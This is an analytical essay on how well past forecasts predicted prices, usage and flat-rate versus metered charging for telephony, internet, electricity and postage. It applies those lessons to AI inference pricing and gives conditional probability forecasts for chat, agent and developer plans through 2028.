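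*The Market Evolution and Sales Takeoff of Product Innovations* (Agarwal and Bayus, 2002) finds that the arrival of new firms explained the timing of takeoffs better than price did across 30 consumer and industrial products launched in the United States over 150 years. Early products are primitive, and new competitors improve them and make buyers more confident in them. *Creating Growth in New Markets* (Bayus, Kang and Agarwal, 2007) accounts for the effects of price and competition on each other. Competition drove prices down, but fast-falling prices discouraged new firms from entering, so a rapid price decline could delay the takeoff. The price of turbojet engines rose before their sales took off, because the engines were getting much better.

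The explanations are hard to separate for the personal computer. Its average price fell about 20 per cent a year from 1974 to 1982, and in 1982 sales rose 291 per cent to more than 3 million, as they would if the price had reached a critical level. But IBM had entered the market the year before, and 93 firms were already selling personal computers by then. Both could have persuaded businesses that the machines were worth buying at their existing price.

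If a single price triggered takeoffs, a product should take off in each country when its price there fell to that level. *Global Takeoff of New Products* examined 16 products in 31 countries and found that the timing depended on wealth, culture and the type of product, and that takeoffs were fastest in Japan and Norway. The effect of wealth fits the idea that people buy once they can afford to, but then the critical price would differ from country to country.

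Networks could have another kind of threshold, critical mass, the number of subscribers beyond which growth sustains itself because each new member makes the service more useful. *Identifying critical mass in the global cellular telephony market* (Grajek and Kretschmer, 2012) modelled this number as a function of price and found that the pull of existing subscribers was generally too weak to produce a critical mass. An earlier draft, *Estimating critical mass in the global cellular telephony market*, reported one, so the result appears to depend on how the model is built.

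All these studies concern the decision to buy a device or join a network, not how much people use it afterwards. Use seems to have grown more smoothly in the historical cases. Long-distance calling grew by about 11 per cent a year for 70 years while its price fell many times over. American electricity generation grew more slowly in the 1950s than before 1932, although the price kept falling. Mobile phone minutes grew by around 40 per cent a year in 1999 and 2000 and by 17 per cent a year from 2002 to 2004, which looks like a market approaching saturation. The yearly figures are too coarse to rule out a brief acceleration at some price, but they can all be explained without one.

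One reason use grew smoothly is that customers have different thresholds. A personal computer, for example, paid for itself at a higher price for heavy users of time-sharing than for light ones. Each customer might switch abruptly at some price, but if those prices are spread out, total use rises gradually. A visible jump needs many customers with similar thresholds, or a change that affects all of them in the same year, such as a new supplier or a cut in a regulated charge like the one American long-distance companies paid.

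## How well forecasters did

Forecasters have done best at predicting costs, at least for technologies that were already getting cheaper. They were mostly right about the direction of change in usage but wrong about its size. Their predictions about whether sellers would keep charging by the unit ranged from accurate to badly wrong.

### Two rules for falling costs

Two simple rules forecast the cost of a technology by assuming that past progress will continue. Moore's law, in its general form, has cost falling by a steady percentage each year. Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 for aircraft, has it falling by a steady percentage each time cumulative production doubles:

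p = B × x^(−w)

Here x is the number of units ever made, B is the cost of the first one, and w sets how fast the cost falls. If x grows at a steady logarithmic rate g, cost also falls at a steady rate, w × g, and the two rules give the same forecast.

Forecasting prices with Wright's law also requires a forecast of production, as batteries for electric trucks show. According to *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition*, each doubling of production cut their price by 28 per cent (w = 0.47), and production grew by 60 per cent a year (g = 0.47), which implies a price fall of about 20 per cent a year. The study forecasts a price of $27 per kilowatt-hour (kWh) of capacity in 2050, compared with about $100 in 2024. The price would reach $27 after four more doublings, which would take only six years at 60 per cent growth, so the forecast must be based on much slower growth.

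Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six such rules on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with 10 to 39 years of data on each. They used hindcasting, which means fitting a rule to the data up to some past year and comparing its forecast with what happened next. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. A rule that combined the two fitted the past well but forecast so poorly that they dropped it from the comparison. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between rules. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) adds that the two laws usually miss in the same direction and by similar amounts, so their agreement is little evidence that a forecast is right.

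Errors grow with the length of the forecast. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from household solar panels would cost 6 cents per kWh in 2020, give or take a factor of two. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents, or a factor of about five either way.

### How large the errors are

Farmer and Lafond worked out how large such errors should be. They treated each year's change in cost as a steady trend plus a random shock, and forecast from the latest cost. The typical squared error in the logarithm of cost, τ years ahead, is then roughly

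K² × (τ + τ²/m)

K is the usual size of the yearly shocks, and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The τ term comes from shocks adding up over time, and the τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated trend. In 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years, the actual squared errors were about twice as large as the formula predicts, because fast years tend to follow fast years. Farmer and Lafond adjusted the formula for this.

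The next table applies the adjusted formula to four technologies, using the rates measured for each. If the formula holds, about two-thirds of outcomes should fall within the range.

| Technology | Forecast fall in cost over ten years | Typical error | Range for the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard disks | 330-fold | Factor of 5.3 | 62-fold to 1,760-fold |
| Transistors | 148-fold | Factor of 3.2 | 47-fold to 470-fold |
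| Solar modules | 2.7-fold | Factor of 2.1 | 1.3-fold to 5.6-fold |
| Milk (US) | 1.2-fold | 9 per cent | 1.1-fold to 1.3-fold |

Fast-improving technologies are therefore the hardest to forecast precisely, although it is easy to predict that they will get much cheaper.

Disk prices also show that a trend can break. From 1981 to 2009 the price of a gigabyte fell by 44 per cent a year. If that trend had continued, a gigabyte would have cost about 0.006 cents in 2022, but Backblaze paid about 1.4 cents, more than 200 times as much. That gap is larger than two typical forecast errors, which together amount to a factor of about 40. Farmer and Lafond include such breaks in their tests and find them too rare and too small to make forecasting useless. Forecasts of up to 11 years showed no significant bias, while over longer periods progress was slightly slower than forecast.

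Tests on processors gave a better result over a shorter period. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes how Zhang and colleagues fitted Moore's law to transistor counts per chip from 1970 to 2014. Every count from the next four years fell inside the forecast range.

All these tests have a selection problem. Farmer and Lafond, for instance, tested only technologies that improved, and a forecaster at the time could not have known which ones would.

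### Experts against trend lines

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) tested forecasts from the two laws and from experts against the actual 2019 costs of six energy technologies. The trend models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. The models' middle estimates were also closer for five of the six, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*.

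The experts' ranges were generally narrower than the models', so the experts were more confident as well as less accurate. But both methods forecast costs that were too high for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues think government policies and market changes sped up progress across the energy sector. They also caution that data on six related technologies over at most ten years cannot show that models always beat experts.

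Experts have been too pessimistic about other fast-improving products. A database of 1,100 expert forecasts for electric trucks pointed to battery packs at around $100 per kWh in 2050, a price the market reached in 2024. *Clean technology cost projections* reports that many projections for solar panels and batteries are still too high. But Farmer and Lafond cite evidence that forecasts of nuclear power's cost in the United States were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

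Experts do better when asked about something they can observe. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a design is and how much it must be altered for each customer. Researchers then use earlier technologies with similar ratings to estimate its rate of cost decline. The resulting cost ranges for three solar and wind technologies overlapped 83 to 100 per cent with actual costs.

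### What customers paid

Lower costs don't always lead to lower prices, because sellers can keep the savings. In 1993 a researcher named Irvin used two economic models to forecast that the price of a private data line in the United States would fall by about half by 1998. It rose by more than half, so customers paid at least three times the forecast price. According to Odlyzko, one of Irvin's models assumed that carriers with idle fibre would keep leasing it cheaply, which stopped making sense when demand for data surged.

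In June 2000 Odlyzko forecast that data transmission prices would soon start falling rapidly, because technology was advancing, carriers were competing and data was becoming the networks' main business. Internet transit prices fell 89 per cent over the next five years, according to William Norton's price series, though Norton's later projection proved too low.

### How much people would use

An AOL spokesman told Krendl (*AMERICA OFF-line*) that the company had expected its 1996 flat fee to raise use by 50 per cent. Use in the first month was more than double the summer's level, and AOL's chairman, Steve Case, admitted to members that the company had "seriously underestimated the surge in demand".

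British internet users overestimated how much unmetered access would increase their time online. Their answers to the Durlacher survey implied that it would triple, but it probably no more than doubled.

The postal reformer Rowland Hill left a forecast precise enough to check year by year. In 1837 Hill argued that a uniform charge, paid in advance, would simplify the work so much that the British Post Office could carry four times as many letters at no extra cost. Parliament introduced penny postage in 1840. Odlyzko gives the Post Office's figures in dollars, from which its costs follow by subtraction:

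| Year | Letters (millions) | Revenue ($ millions) | Costs ($ millions) | Profit ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1839 | 75.9 | 11.95 | 3.78 | 8.17 |
| 1840 | 168.8 | 6.80 | 4.30 | 2.50 |
| 1847 | 322.1 | 10.91 | 5.99 | 4.92 |
| 1851 | 360.6 | 12.11 | 6.52 | 5.59 |
| 1856 | 478.4 | 14.34 | 8.30 | 6.04 |

The number of letters more than doubled in the first year, though some of the new ones had probably been smuggled before to avoid the old charges. It did not reach four times the 1839 number until 1847, when costs were 58 per cent higher. Hill was still right that extra letters were cheap to carry. The 246 million additional letters added about 0.9 cents each to costs, less than half the penny charge of roughly 2 cents.

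The reform hurt the government's income much more than Hill had predicted. Revenue per letter fell by about three-quarters, so the number of letters would have had to almost quadruple immediately to keep revenue steady. Revenue took 12 years to recover, and profit about 25. Britain also grew richer and more populous in those years, so the reform was not responsible for all of the recovery. The reform also differed from Hill's proposal, which had two stages.

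Odlyzko's record on mobile phones is mixed. In 2000 he thought the United States might struggle to catch up with other rich countries in mobile use, because mobile calls competed with free local calls on landlines. By 2013 Americans used more mobile minutes per subscriber than people in any other country, which Odlyzko credits to the large allowances that AT&T had introduced in 1998. The 2013 paper also rejected widespread projections that mobile data would keep doubling every year. Traffic more than doubled in 2015, but growth then averaged about 33 per cent a year until 2023.

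### How people would pay

In a 1961 lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the computer scientist John McCarthy suggested that computing might become a public utility like the telephone system, with subscribers paying only for the capacity they used. Martin Greenberger, also of MIT, wrote in The Atlantic in 1964 that by 2000 a commercial online computer service might be as common as the telephone was then. Douglas Parkhill developed the idea of computing as a utility in his 1966 book *The Challenge of the Computer Utility*.

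Time-sharing firms and later cloud companies did sell computing to businesses this way, but households bought their own computers. By 2000, many American homes were paying a flat fee to go online.

The 1905 investigation called unlimited telephone service in New York financially unsound. Its conclusion was about large cities, and New York and Chicago did become the main American exceptions to flat local fees. The investigators also thought unlimited service held back the growth of the telephone business, but Americans with flat fees later talked far more than people in countries that metered local calls.

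Pravin Varaiya was less accurate when he claimed in 1999 that flat-rate internet access was "unviable". Most American households still pay a flat fee for wired broadband. He was right that a few users produce most of the traffic, but carrying it costs little. If 20 per cent of homes account for 80 per cent of traffic, each of those homes uses four times the average, and its wholesale bandwidth would cost less than $3 a month at 2026 prices.

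Many others shared Varaiya's view. *Why the Internet won't be metered* (2000) quotes a press item according to which many experts, especially Bob Metcalfe, a co-inventor of Ethernet, thought internet access should be metered so that light users would not subsidise heavy ones. That was advice, so it can't be scored as a forecast. Odlyzko disagreed in his long history of communications and in a shorter article, Odlyzko (2000), in *Should flat-rate internet pricing continue?*, arguing that simple prices had usually served both customers and sellers better.

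Odlyzko wrote in June 2000 that American long-distance calling was "clearly headed" towards flat rates. He also warned that flat rates might not be feasible there, because access charges, the per-minute payments to local telephone companies, were by far the largest cost. Those charges were a real obstacle, but regulators cut them in July 2000, and his forecast proved right when unlimited plans followed within a few years.

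Odlyzko was also right about flat fees for home internet access. He was less successful with the main fibre networks behind it, where he argued for keeping flat rates but sellers of transit still usually bill by measured use.

In the 2013 paper, Odlyzko expected flat rates to suit wired networks and simple limits on use to prevail on wireless ones. The wireless forecast looked accurate for about three years, until the large carriers made unlimited data their main offer again. But the paper had also said that companies would want to restrain use and protect low-data services such as messaging, and slowing down heavy users does both.

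### Scoring the forecasts

In the table, "partly right" means that a forecast was right about the direction of a change but wrong about its size, or was right for only some customers or years.

| Forecast | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|
| **Price** | | |
| Irvin, 1993: private data lines at half the price by 1998 | Price rose by more than half | Wrong |
| Odlyzko, 2000: rapid fall in data transmission prices soon | Transit fell 89% by 2005 | Right |
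| Norton, 2010: transit at 63 cents in 2015 | $1.20 in two large cities | Partly right |
| **Use** | | |
| Hill, 1837: four times the letters at no extra cost | Reached in 1847, with costs up 58% | Partly right |
| AOL, 1996: use up 50% | Up about 120% in the first month | Partly right |
| Durlacher survey of British users, about 2000: time online triples | About double | Partly right |
| Odlyzko, 2000: Americans may lag in mobile use | Most minutes per subscriber in the world by 2013 | Wrong |
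| **Form of charging** | | |
| New York investigation, 1905: unlimited local calls unsound in large cities | Metered in New York and Chicago, flat in most other places | Partly right |
| Strauss, 1954: electricity too cheap to meter | Still metered | Wrong |
| McCarthy, Greenberger and Parkhill, 1961–66: computing as a utility | True for businesses, while households bought computers | Partly right |
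| Varaiya, 1999: flat-rate internet unviable | Still standard for American homes in 2026 | Wrong |
| Odlyzko, 2000: flat-rate long distance | Unlimited plans by about 2002 | Right |
| Odlyzko, 2000: flat-rate home internet | Still standard, sometimes with a cap | Right |
| Odlyzko, 2013: flat rates for wired networks | Mostly flat, with high caps on some plans | Right |
| Odlyzko, 2013: limits on wireless use | Unlimited by 2017, but slower for heavy users | Partly right |

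The three price forecasts in the table did no better than the rest. The case for price forecasting is based on the thousands of hindcasts, which also show how wrong a forecast is likely to be. Even an accurate price forecast would not have predicted when metering would end. Electricity got cheaper for 70 years and stayed metered, while long-distance calls became unmetered after a change in regulation.

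All four correct forecasts are Odlyzko's, and most of them depended on judging what extra use cost the seller. But Odlyzko is also the source for much of the rest of the list, and he quoted Varaiya and the 1905 investigation to argue against them. Correct forecasts that a service would stay metered, such as the electrical industry's replies to Strauss, rarely get quoted because nothing surprising followed.

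People tend to remember forecasts that turned out either brilliant or absurd. Western Union's decision to stay with the telegraph instead of the telephone is famous because it now looks ridiculous. Odlyzko notes that it seemed reasonable at the time, and that while some people foresaw a telephone in every home, more expected the telephone to play a much smaller role.

A fairer method is to check every forecast that one source published. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* did this for the breakthrough technologies that MIT's Technology Review picked, and judged the forecasts poor. Nobody seems to have done this for forecasts about metering.

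## How far the record applies to AI inference

The earlier cases can guide a forecast about AI only where AI resembles them. Everyday chat is like a telephone call, because the customer's time limits how much they use. An agent is more like an electric heater, which can run while its owner sleeps. Developers buy tokens much as businesses buy bandwidth and storage, which sellers still charge for by the unit.

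### What the industry predicts

In July 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Federal Reserve conference that the industry seemed "about to deliver" intelligence too cheap to meter. He said the cost of a unit of intelligence had fallen more than tenfold in each of the previous five years (Lichtenberg 2025, *‘Intelligence too cheap to meter’ is AI’s next frontier, Sam Altman says*). In March 2026 he told an infrastructure conference that people would buy intelligence from OpenAI "on a meter", like electricity or water. In the same talk he again said intelligence should become too cheap to meter, a phrase he admitted "didn't quite work" for energy (Gizmodo, *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility*).

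The two statements conflict only if "too cheap to meter" means that sellers will stop counting tokens. Altman may have meant that tokens will be so cheap that few people worry about the bill, in which case sellers can still charge by the unit, as many water suppliers do.

Roytburg reports that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wants to "get us away from token-counting" and charge for completed work. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, said in March 2026 that an unlimited AI plan might now be "like having an unlimited electricity plan", according to Briefly's *OpenAI is rethinking ChatGPT pricing*. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* expects Anthropic to replace its subscriptions with charges based on use.

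OpenAI has had trouble setting flat fees. In an interview quoted by Willison (2025), Turley said the company based its $20 price on a four-question survey posted on Discord, while demand kept overwhelming the product. Altman chose the $200 price of ChatGPT Pro himself and expected a profit, but the plan lost money, according to Fortune (2025).

The research firm Gartner (2026) forecasts that running a model with a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, will cost sellers over 90 per cent less in 2030 than in 2025. That is a decline of at least 37 per cent a year, or a halving at least every 18 months. The price of reaching a given test score has fallen much faster, partly because small models catch up with large ones. Gartner's forecast excludes that effect because it holds model size constant. Gartner expects sellers to keep some of the savings from lower running costs, and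 customers to spend more in total because an agent uses 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as a chatbot.

### Ten services compared

The table shows each service's record, mostly in the United States, with AI for comparison. "Years to unmetered" is the time from the first commercial sale to the first mainstream offer under which another unit cost the user nothing.

| Service | Price halved every | Years to unmetered | Unmetered offer withdrawn? | Do professional buyers pay by use? |
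|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer time | 1–2 years (computation) | 16, by buying a computer | No | Yes |
| Local calls | 14 years (1894–1910) | 0 | No, though Britain withdrew it | Just over half did in 1989 |
| Long-distance calls | 7 years (1970–2000) | 85 or more | No | No figure |
| Mobile calls | 3 years (1998–2004) | 25 | No | No figure |
| Mobile data | 2.5 years (2015–25) | 8 | Yes, then restored | No figure |
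| Home internet | 2.3 years (1996–2025) | 17 | Only by some sellers | See wholesale bandwidth |
| Wholesale bandwidth | 2 years (1998–2026) | 0 | Yes, mostly | Yes |
| Data storage | 1.2 years (1981–2009), 5–6 since 2011 | 16, by buying a disk | Yes, by four online services | Yes |
| Electricity | 13–14 years (1900–70), no real fall since | 0, by the bulb | Yes, in the 1880s | Yes |
| Water | No series | 0 in many places | Yes, in New York from 1985 | No figure |
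| AI inference | 1–5 months at fixed capability | 2.5, for chat | Tighter limits on agents | Yes |

Households can use seven of these services without paying for each unit: computer time, the three kinds of telephone service, mobile data, home internet, and storage on their own disks. With electricity and water included, the base rate for becoming unmetered is seven out of nine, or 78 per cent. It would be 100 per cent without those two, and 70 per cent if the list also included postage, which senders still pay by the letter. The rate depends so much on which services are included that it is of little use as a probability for AI.

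How often sellers withdrew unmetered use is more informative. Sellers offered households unmetered use of six of the first eight services, and the main sellers withdrew it for two of those six, mobile data and online storage. Including electricity and water raises the share withdrawn from 33 to 50 per cent.

In these eight cases, sellers generally kept unmetered offers when using the service took up the customer's time and withdrew them when it did not. The main American sellers kept unmetered local, long-distance and mobile calls and home internet. Calls took up the customer's time, and dial-up internet mostly did too. Sellers withdrew unmetered mobile data, online storage, electricity and water, which can all be used with nobody present. The pattern fits the condition for a viable flat fee, because a customer's free hours limit average use when using a service takes up time. However, it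 comes from only eight cases, sorted after the outcomes were known, and the sorting is debatable. Home broadband can also run unattended, yet its sellers have mostly set high caps or none.

The median time to an unmetered offer also depends on which services are counted. Five services started out metered and later became unmetered, if computer time and storage count as one because people bought the disk with the computer. They took 8, 16, 17, 25 and at least 85 years, a median of 17. Adding electricity, which American households have bought by the unit since the 1880s, raises the median to 21.

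Among the five services, those whose prices fell faster tended to become unmetered sooner (the rank correlation is 0.7, where 1 would mean the order matched exactly). With so few cases this could be chance, and the price data for mobile data and home internet begin only when or after the first unmetered offers appeared. Wholesale bandwidth is still metered, although its price fell as fast as most of the others.

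### Full chips and idle chips

The usual argument against unmetered AI is that every token uses scarce chip time and electricity, whereas a telephone network costs about the same to run however much people talk. blog.majid.info calls long-distance telephony "almost entirely a fixed cost activity". If AI companies could always run another request at almost no cost, a flat fee would be as natural for them as it was for SBC.

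AI companies also have large fixed costs. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. That is about 12 years of revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026, when revenue was $16.8 billion, though the commitments fall due over many years and revenue was growing by 45 per cent a quarter. Customers have made no matching commitment and can leave at any time (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Once Anthropic has paid for a chip, using its idle time to run another request costs little more than the electricity.

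Odlyzko finds that telecommunications needs less capital per dollar of revenue than electricity or roads do, contrary to the common view that it needs unusually heavy investment. His case for flat rates on wired networks and limits on mobile ones depended on whether capacity kept ahead of demand.

In 2026 AI looked more like the mobile case. Rents for Nvidia's chips were rising in November, and sellers were rationing use at busy hours. OpenAI dropped the five-hour limit on its agents for a few weeks that summer, then restored it in August for subscribers to its $20 Plus plan. According to 9to5Mac, an OpenAI employee said the limit "allows us to smoothen the load on our compute" and keeps the weekly allowance generous.

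The chip shortage could end. Companies have borrowed to build data centres before finding tenants, and Morgan Stanley has warned that up to $300 billion of the bonds behind them could be at risk if token prices fall too far, Roytburg reports. If demand disappoints, owners of idle chips will have the same motive to sell unlimited use that owners of idle fibre had. Scarcity is therefore a reason to expect metering only while chips are fully used, and nobody can forecast that more than a year or two ahead.

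### Better models and steady bills

As home internet got cheaper, American households bought faster connections instead of paying less. AI buyers have similarly moved to better models.

A home internet provider can sell unlimited use partly because the speed of the line limits how much the heaviest customer can download. But a better AI model usually costs more per token, and nothing about it limits how many tokens a customer uses. The message limits in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits* depend heavily on the model. A standard subscriber can send the agent 250 to 2,000 messages every five hours if it runs on GPT-5.6 Luna, but only 5 to 45 if it runs on GPT-6 Astra, one of the most capable models.

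People also seem to value better models more than they valued extra bandwidth. Odlyzko suggests that the value of a connection grows roughly with the logarithm of its speed, so a line a thousand times faster is worth only 50% more. If the value of intelligence grew that slowly, buyers would soon settle for cheap models, but most of the money spent on OpenRouter still goes to closed models.

There is a limit to what buyers will spend on inference. In May 2026 Amazon and Meta closed the internal leaderboards that ranked employees by token use, and in August the top 1 per cent of spenders among Ramp's customers cut their spending per employee by nearly 10 per cent. Roytburg put that group's monthly spending at about $7,200 per employee. Ramp's figure for the median firm in the group was $10,200 in October, so if the two figures are comparable, the cut does not seem to have lasted.

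A seller can make one tier of its service unmetered and ration the rest. For example, it can give away a model that was impressive two years earlier and charge for the newest. GitHub leaves code completions unmetered, while its agent uses up credits. Gartner expects the price of routine tokens to approach zero and advanced reasoning to stay expensive.

### How much one person can use

A subscriber who spends an hour a day reading a chatbot's answers at 250 words a minute reads 15,000 words, or 20,000 tokens, a day and 600,000 tokens a month. If the average answer is 400 tokens, that takes 1,500 requests. On OpenRouter a person's request averages about 3,600 tokens, most of them input, so the monthly total is 5.4 million tokens. At the list prices of August 2026, without caching, those tokens would cost about $1.70 on GPT-5.6 Luna and $42 on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's own costs are lower than its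 list prices, so a $20 subscription should comfortably cover an hour a day with the small model and might cover it with the large one.

Reasoning weakens this limit. A model can write thousands of reasoning tokens that nobody reads before it gives a short answer, so the cost of a question no longer depends on how long the answer takes to read. According to *ChatGPT and Codex will share usage limits for paid users* (Keverenge, 2026), OpenAI measures ChatGPT and Codex use in tokens instead of messages from December 2026, but exempts its quick "Instant" chat. Business customers get "virtually unlimited" Instant chat, but if ChatGPT automatically starts reasoning during a chat, that may count against their allowance. OpenAI also forbids them to extract data automatically, share an account or resell access, because any of these would let one subscription serve more than one person's needs.

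Agents have no such limit. An agent running day and night at two conversations an hour, each of the average length on OpenRouter, would get through 1,440 a month. With caching, these would cost about $18,700 on Sol and $730 on Luna. Sol's price would have to fall 94-fold for a $200 subscription to cover that use. That would take two years if prices fall tenfold a year, just under three if they fall fivefold, and ten at the rate Gartner forecasts. By then the subscriber would probably want a newer model.

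Few people keep an agent running all month. The best evidence is Stevens (2026), *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, which used Ramp's records to find out on which days American businesses use tokens. If agents worked around the clock, Sunday would account for about a seventh (14.3 per cent) of the week's tokens. Its share was 9.8 per cent in the last quarter of 2025 and fell to 6.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, almost the same as its 6.5 per cent share of card transactions. Stevens concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI work during office hours.

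The figures are consistent with a fair amount of unattended work. If people's own use stopped on Sundays, agents running evenly all week could account for up to 44 per cent of tokens, which is seven times Sunday's share. If people's own use followed the weekly pattern of card transactions, such agents would account for none. The actual share is presumably in between, and the upper limit has fallen from 69 per cent. Some unattended agents would not show up in this estimate. One that answers customers' messages, for example, works when the customers write, which is mostly on weekdays.

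A more serious limitation is that starting the work takes far less time than doing it. An employee may start five agents before lunch, each of which uses more tokens than the employee could read in a month. The working-week figures show that people still decide when agents run, but they don't show that people's time limits how many tokens each agent uses. Odlyzko (2007) wrote in *Network end users to pull down 2 gigabytes a day, continuously?*, a message to network engineers, that cheap, frequently used things tend towards flat rates but that extreme differences in use between customers can reverse the tendency. Among Ramp's customers, the median firm in the top 1 per cent spends 625 times as much per employee as the median firm overall.

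If many of the chips that serve businesses are idle at weekends, sellers can offer more generous terms then, unless households or the sellers' own research fill the spare capacity. Sprint did much the same with unlimited weekend calls in 1998.

### Running a model at home

Customers could avoid token charges by running an open-weight model on their own machine, much as they once avoided time-sharing fees by using their own computers. In November 2026 Willison was running Qwen 3.8, a Chinese model with 27 billion parameters, on a laptop. The running cost of such a model is the electricity, which would be about $14 a month at the average American household rate if the laptop drew 100 watts continuously.

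Whether the machine pays for itself depends on the bills it replaces. If a buyer spends an extra $2,000 on a computer powerful enough to run a good model and keeps it for three years, the extra cost is $56 a month. The median firm among Ramp's customers spends $16 a month per employee, so it would lose money by buying one for each employee. A subscriber to a $200-a-month plan would recover the cost in ten months if the local model could do all the same work.

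Two things make this harder than it was in 1981. The price of tokens from small hosted models is falling quickly, while the real price of time-sharing fell slowly. A customer can already buy about 110 average agent conversations on Luna for $56 a month, and the same money will probably buy more next year. Memory prices also rose during 2026, which made it more expensive to build a computer that can hold a large model.

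The other difference is quality. The personal computer responded faster than a time-sharing terminal, but a model small enough for a laptop is worse than the best hosted models, a serious drawback for customers who keep switching to the newest model. Only 3.6 per cent of businesses on Ramp use open or Chinese models, according to Roytburg, though developers on OpenRouter use them heavily through hosting companies. Local models are more likely to take over routine work, where the metered price is already low, than to end metering for the work that makes up most of the bill.

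### Forecasts to the end of 2028

These forecasts combine the frequencies above with judgements about how AI differs from the earlier services. Each forecast depends on a condition that anyone can check.

| On 31 December 2028 | If | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| **Chat:** ChatGPT Plus, or its successor, includes quick text chat with no allowance | OpenAI still sells individuals a monthly plan | 75–90% |
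| **Agents:** OpenAI, Anthropic or Google sells individuals a plan for $250 a month or less that includes its agent with no allowance | Plus still had a five-hour limit on agents at the end of 2027 | 3–10% |
| **Agents:** the same | Plus had no such limit at the end of 2027 | 15–35% |
| **Developers:** OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each list a price per token for their most capable model on general sale | All three still sell models to developers | 90–97% |

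The chat forecast starts from the four services that took up the customer's time, none of which lost its unmetered offer. Zero out of four does not mean zero risk. A common correction, known as Laplace's rule, adds one imaginary case of each outcome, which gives a risk of

(0 + 1) / (4 + 2) ≈ 17 per cent

That leaves an 83 per cent chance that unmetered chat survives. The historical offers lasted for decades and the forecast covers only two years, which is a reason to raise that figure. But chat increasingly includes reasoning, and the head of ChatGPT has publicly questioned unlimited plans, which are reasons to lower it. The range is based on the assumption that these adjustments roughly cancel out.

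The chat forecast can be judged against OpenAI's *Understanding ChatGPT and Codex usage limits*, which stated in December 2026 that Instant chat does not draw on a subscriber's allowance. The forecast fails if the page in force on the closing date gives a number of messages or tokens after which quick chat stops, slows, costs extra or moves to a smaller model. Rules against automated use and resale do not count as an allowance. OpenAI changes these pages often, so the judge should use a copy archived on the closing date.

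For agents, the starting point is how long metering lasted elsewhere. By the end of 2028, eight and a half years will have passed since OpenAI first sold tokens. Only one of the five services that lost a meter, mobile data, had an unmetered offer by that age, which gives 20 per cent, or odds of 0.25 to 1. Including electricity lowers this to 17 per cent. The next step is to multiply the odds by a factor for each difference:

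0.25 × 2 × ½ × ½ = 0.125, or a probability of 11 per cent

The doubling accounts for how fast AI prices are falling. One halving accounts for agents' ability to run unattended, since sellers withdrew unmetered offers of all four services that could run unattended. The other accounts for the market's direction in 2025 and 2026, when GitHub, Cursor and OpenAI all tied their allowances more closely to tokens. The factors are judgements, and the last two overlap, because sellers tightened limits partly in response to unattended use. With only one halving, the result would be 20 per cent. A range of 5 to 20 per cent is reasonable before taking the condition into account.

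The condition on the five-hour limit is a rough sign of whether chips are full at busy times. If they are, AI companies would find it hard to supply an unlimited plan at any price individuals would pay. Otherwise, they may bring back unlimited plans, as mobile carriers did in 2016 and 2017.

To settle the agent forecast, the plan must have been on sale for at least six months and must cover the company's default model for agents. A plan has an allowance if it slows down or switches to a smaller model after a certain amount of use, or if it sells credits for the excess, as OpenAI's *Using Credits for Flexible Usage in ChatGPT (Personal plans)* describes. A limit on how many agents can run at once does not count as an allowance. It works like the speed of an internet port and is the most likely way for a seller to offer unlimited use while limiting its own costs.

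The developer forecast has the most direct precedents. Sellers of transit have metered it since at least 1999, and Amazon has metered servers and storage since 2006. That makes 67 product-years without a general switch to unmetered prices. Laplace's rule puts the chance of a switch at 1 in 69 per product per year, or about 3 per cent over two years. The true risk is probably higher, because the forecast fails if any of the three companies changes course and because AI pricing is much younger. Odlyzko's view that complicated prices survive mainly in sales between businesses also favours metering here. About 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue came from business customers, according to Morningstar, and by April 2026 more than 1,000 customers were each spending at a rate of over $1 million a year.

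The developer forecast is judged by the companies' public price lists. A discount for committing to a volume still counts as a price per token, but a fixed fee for unlimited use does not. If OpenAI starts charging businesses for completed work, as Friar would like, the forecast holds as long as developers can still buy by the token. The chance that OpenAI publishes a price per completed task for at least one product by the same date is perhaps 25 to 50 per cent. That estimate rests on little more than her remark and the example of the payroll bureaus, which could price completed work more easily because it is clear when a payslip is finished and each one costs about the same to produce.
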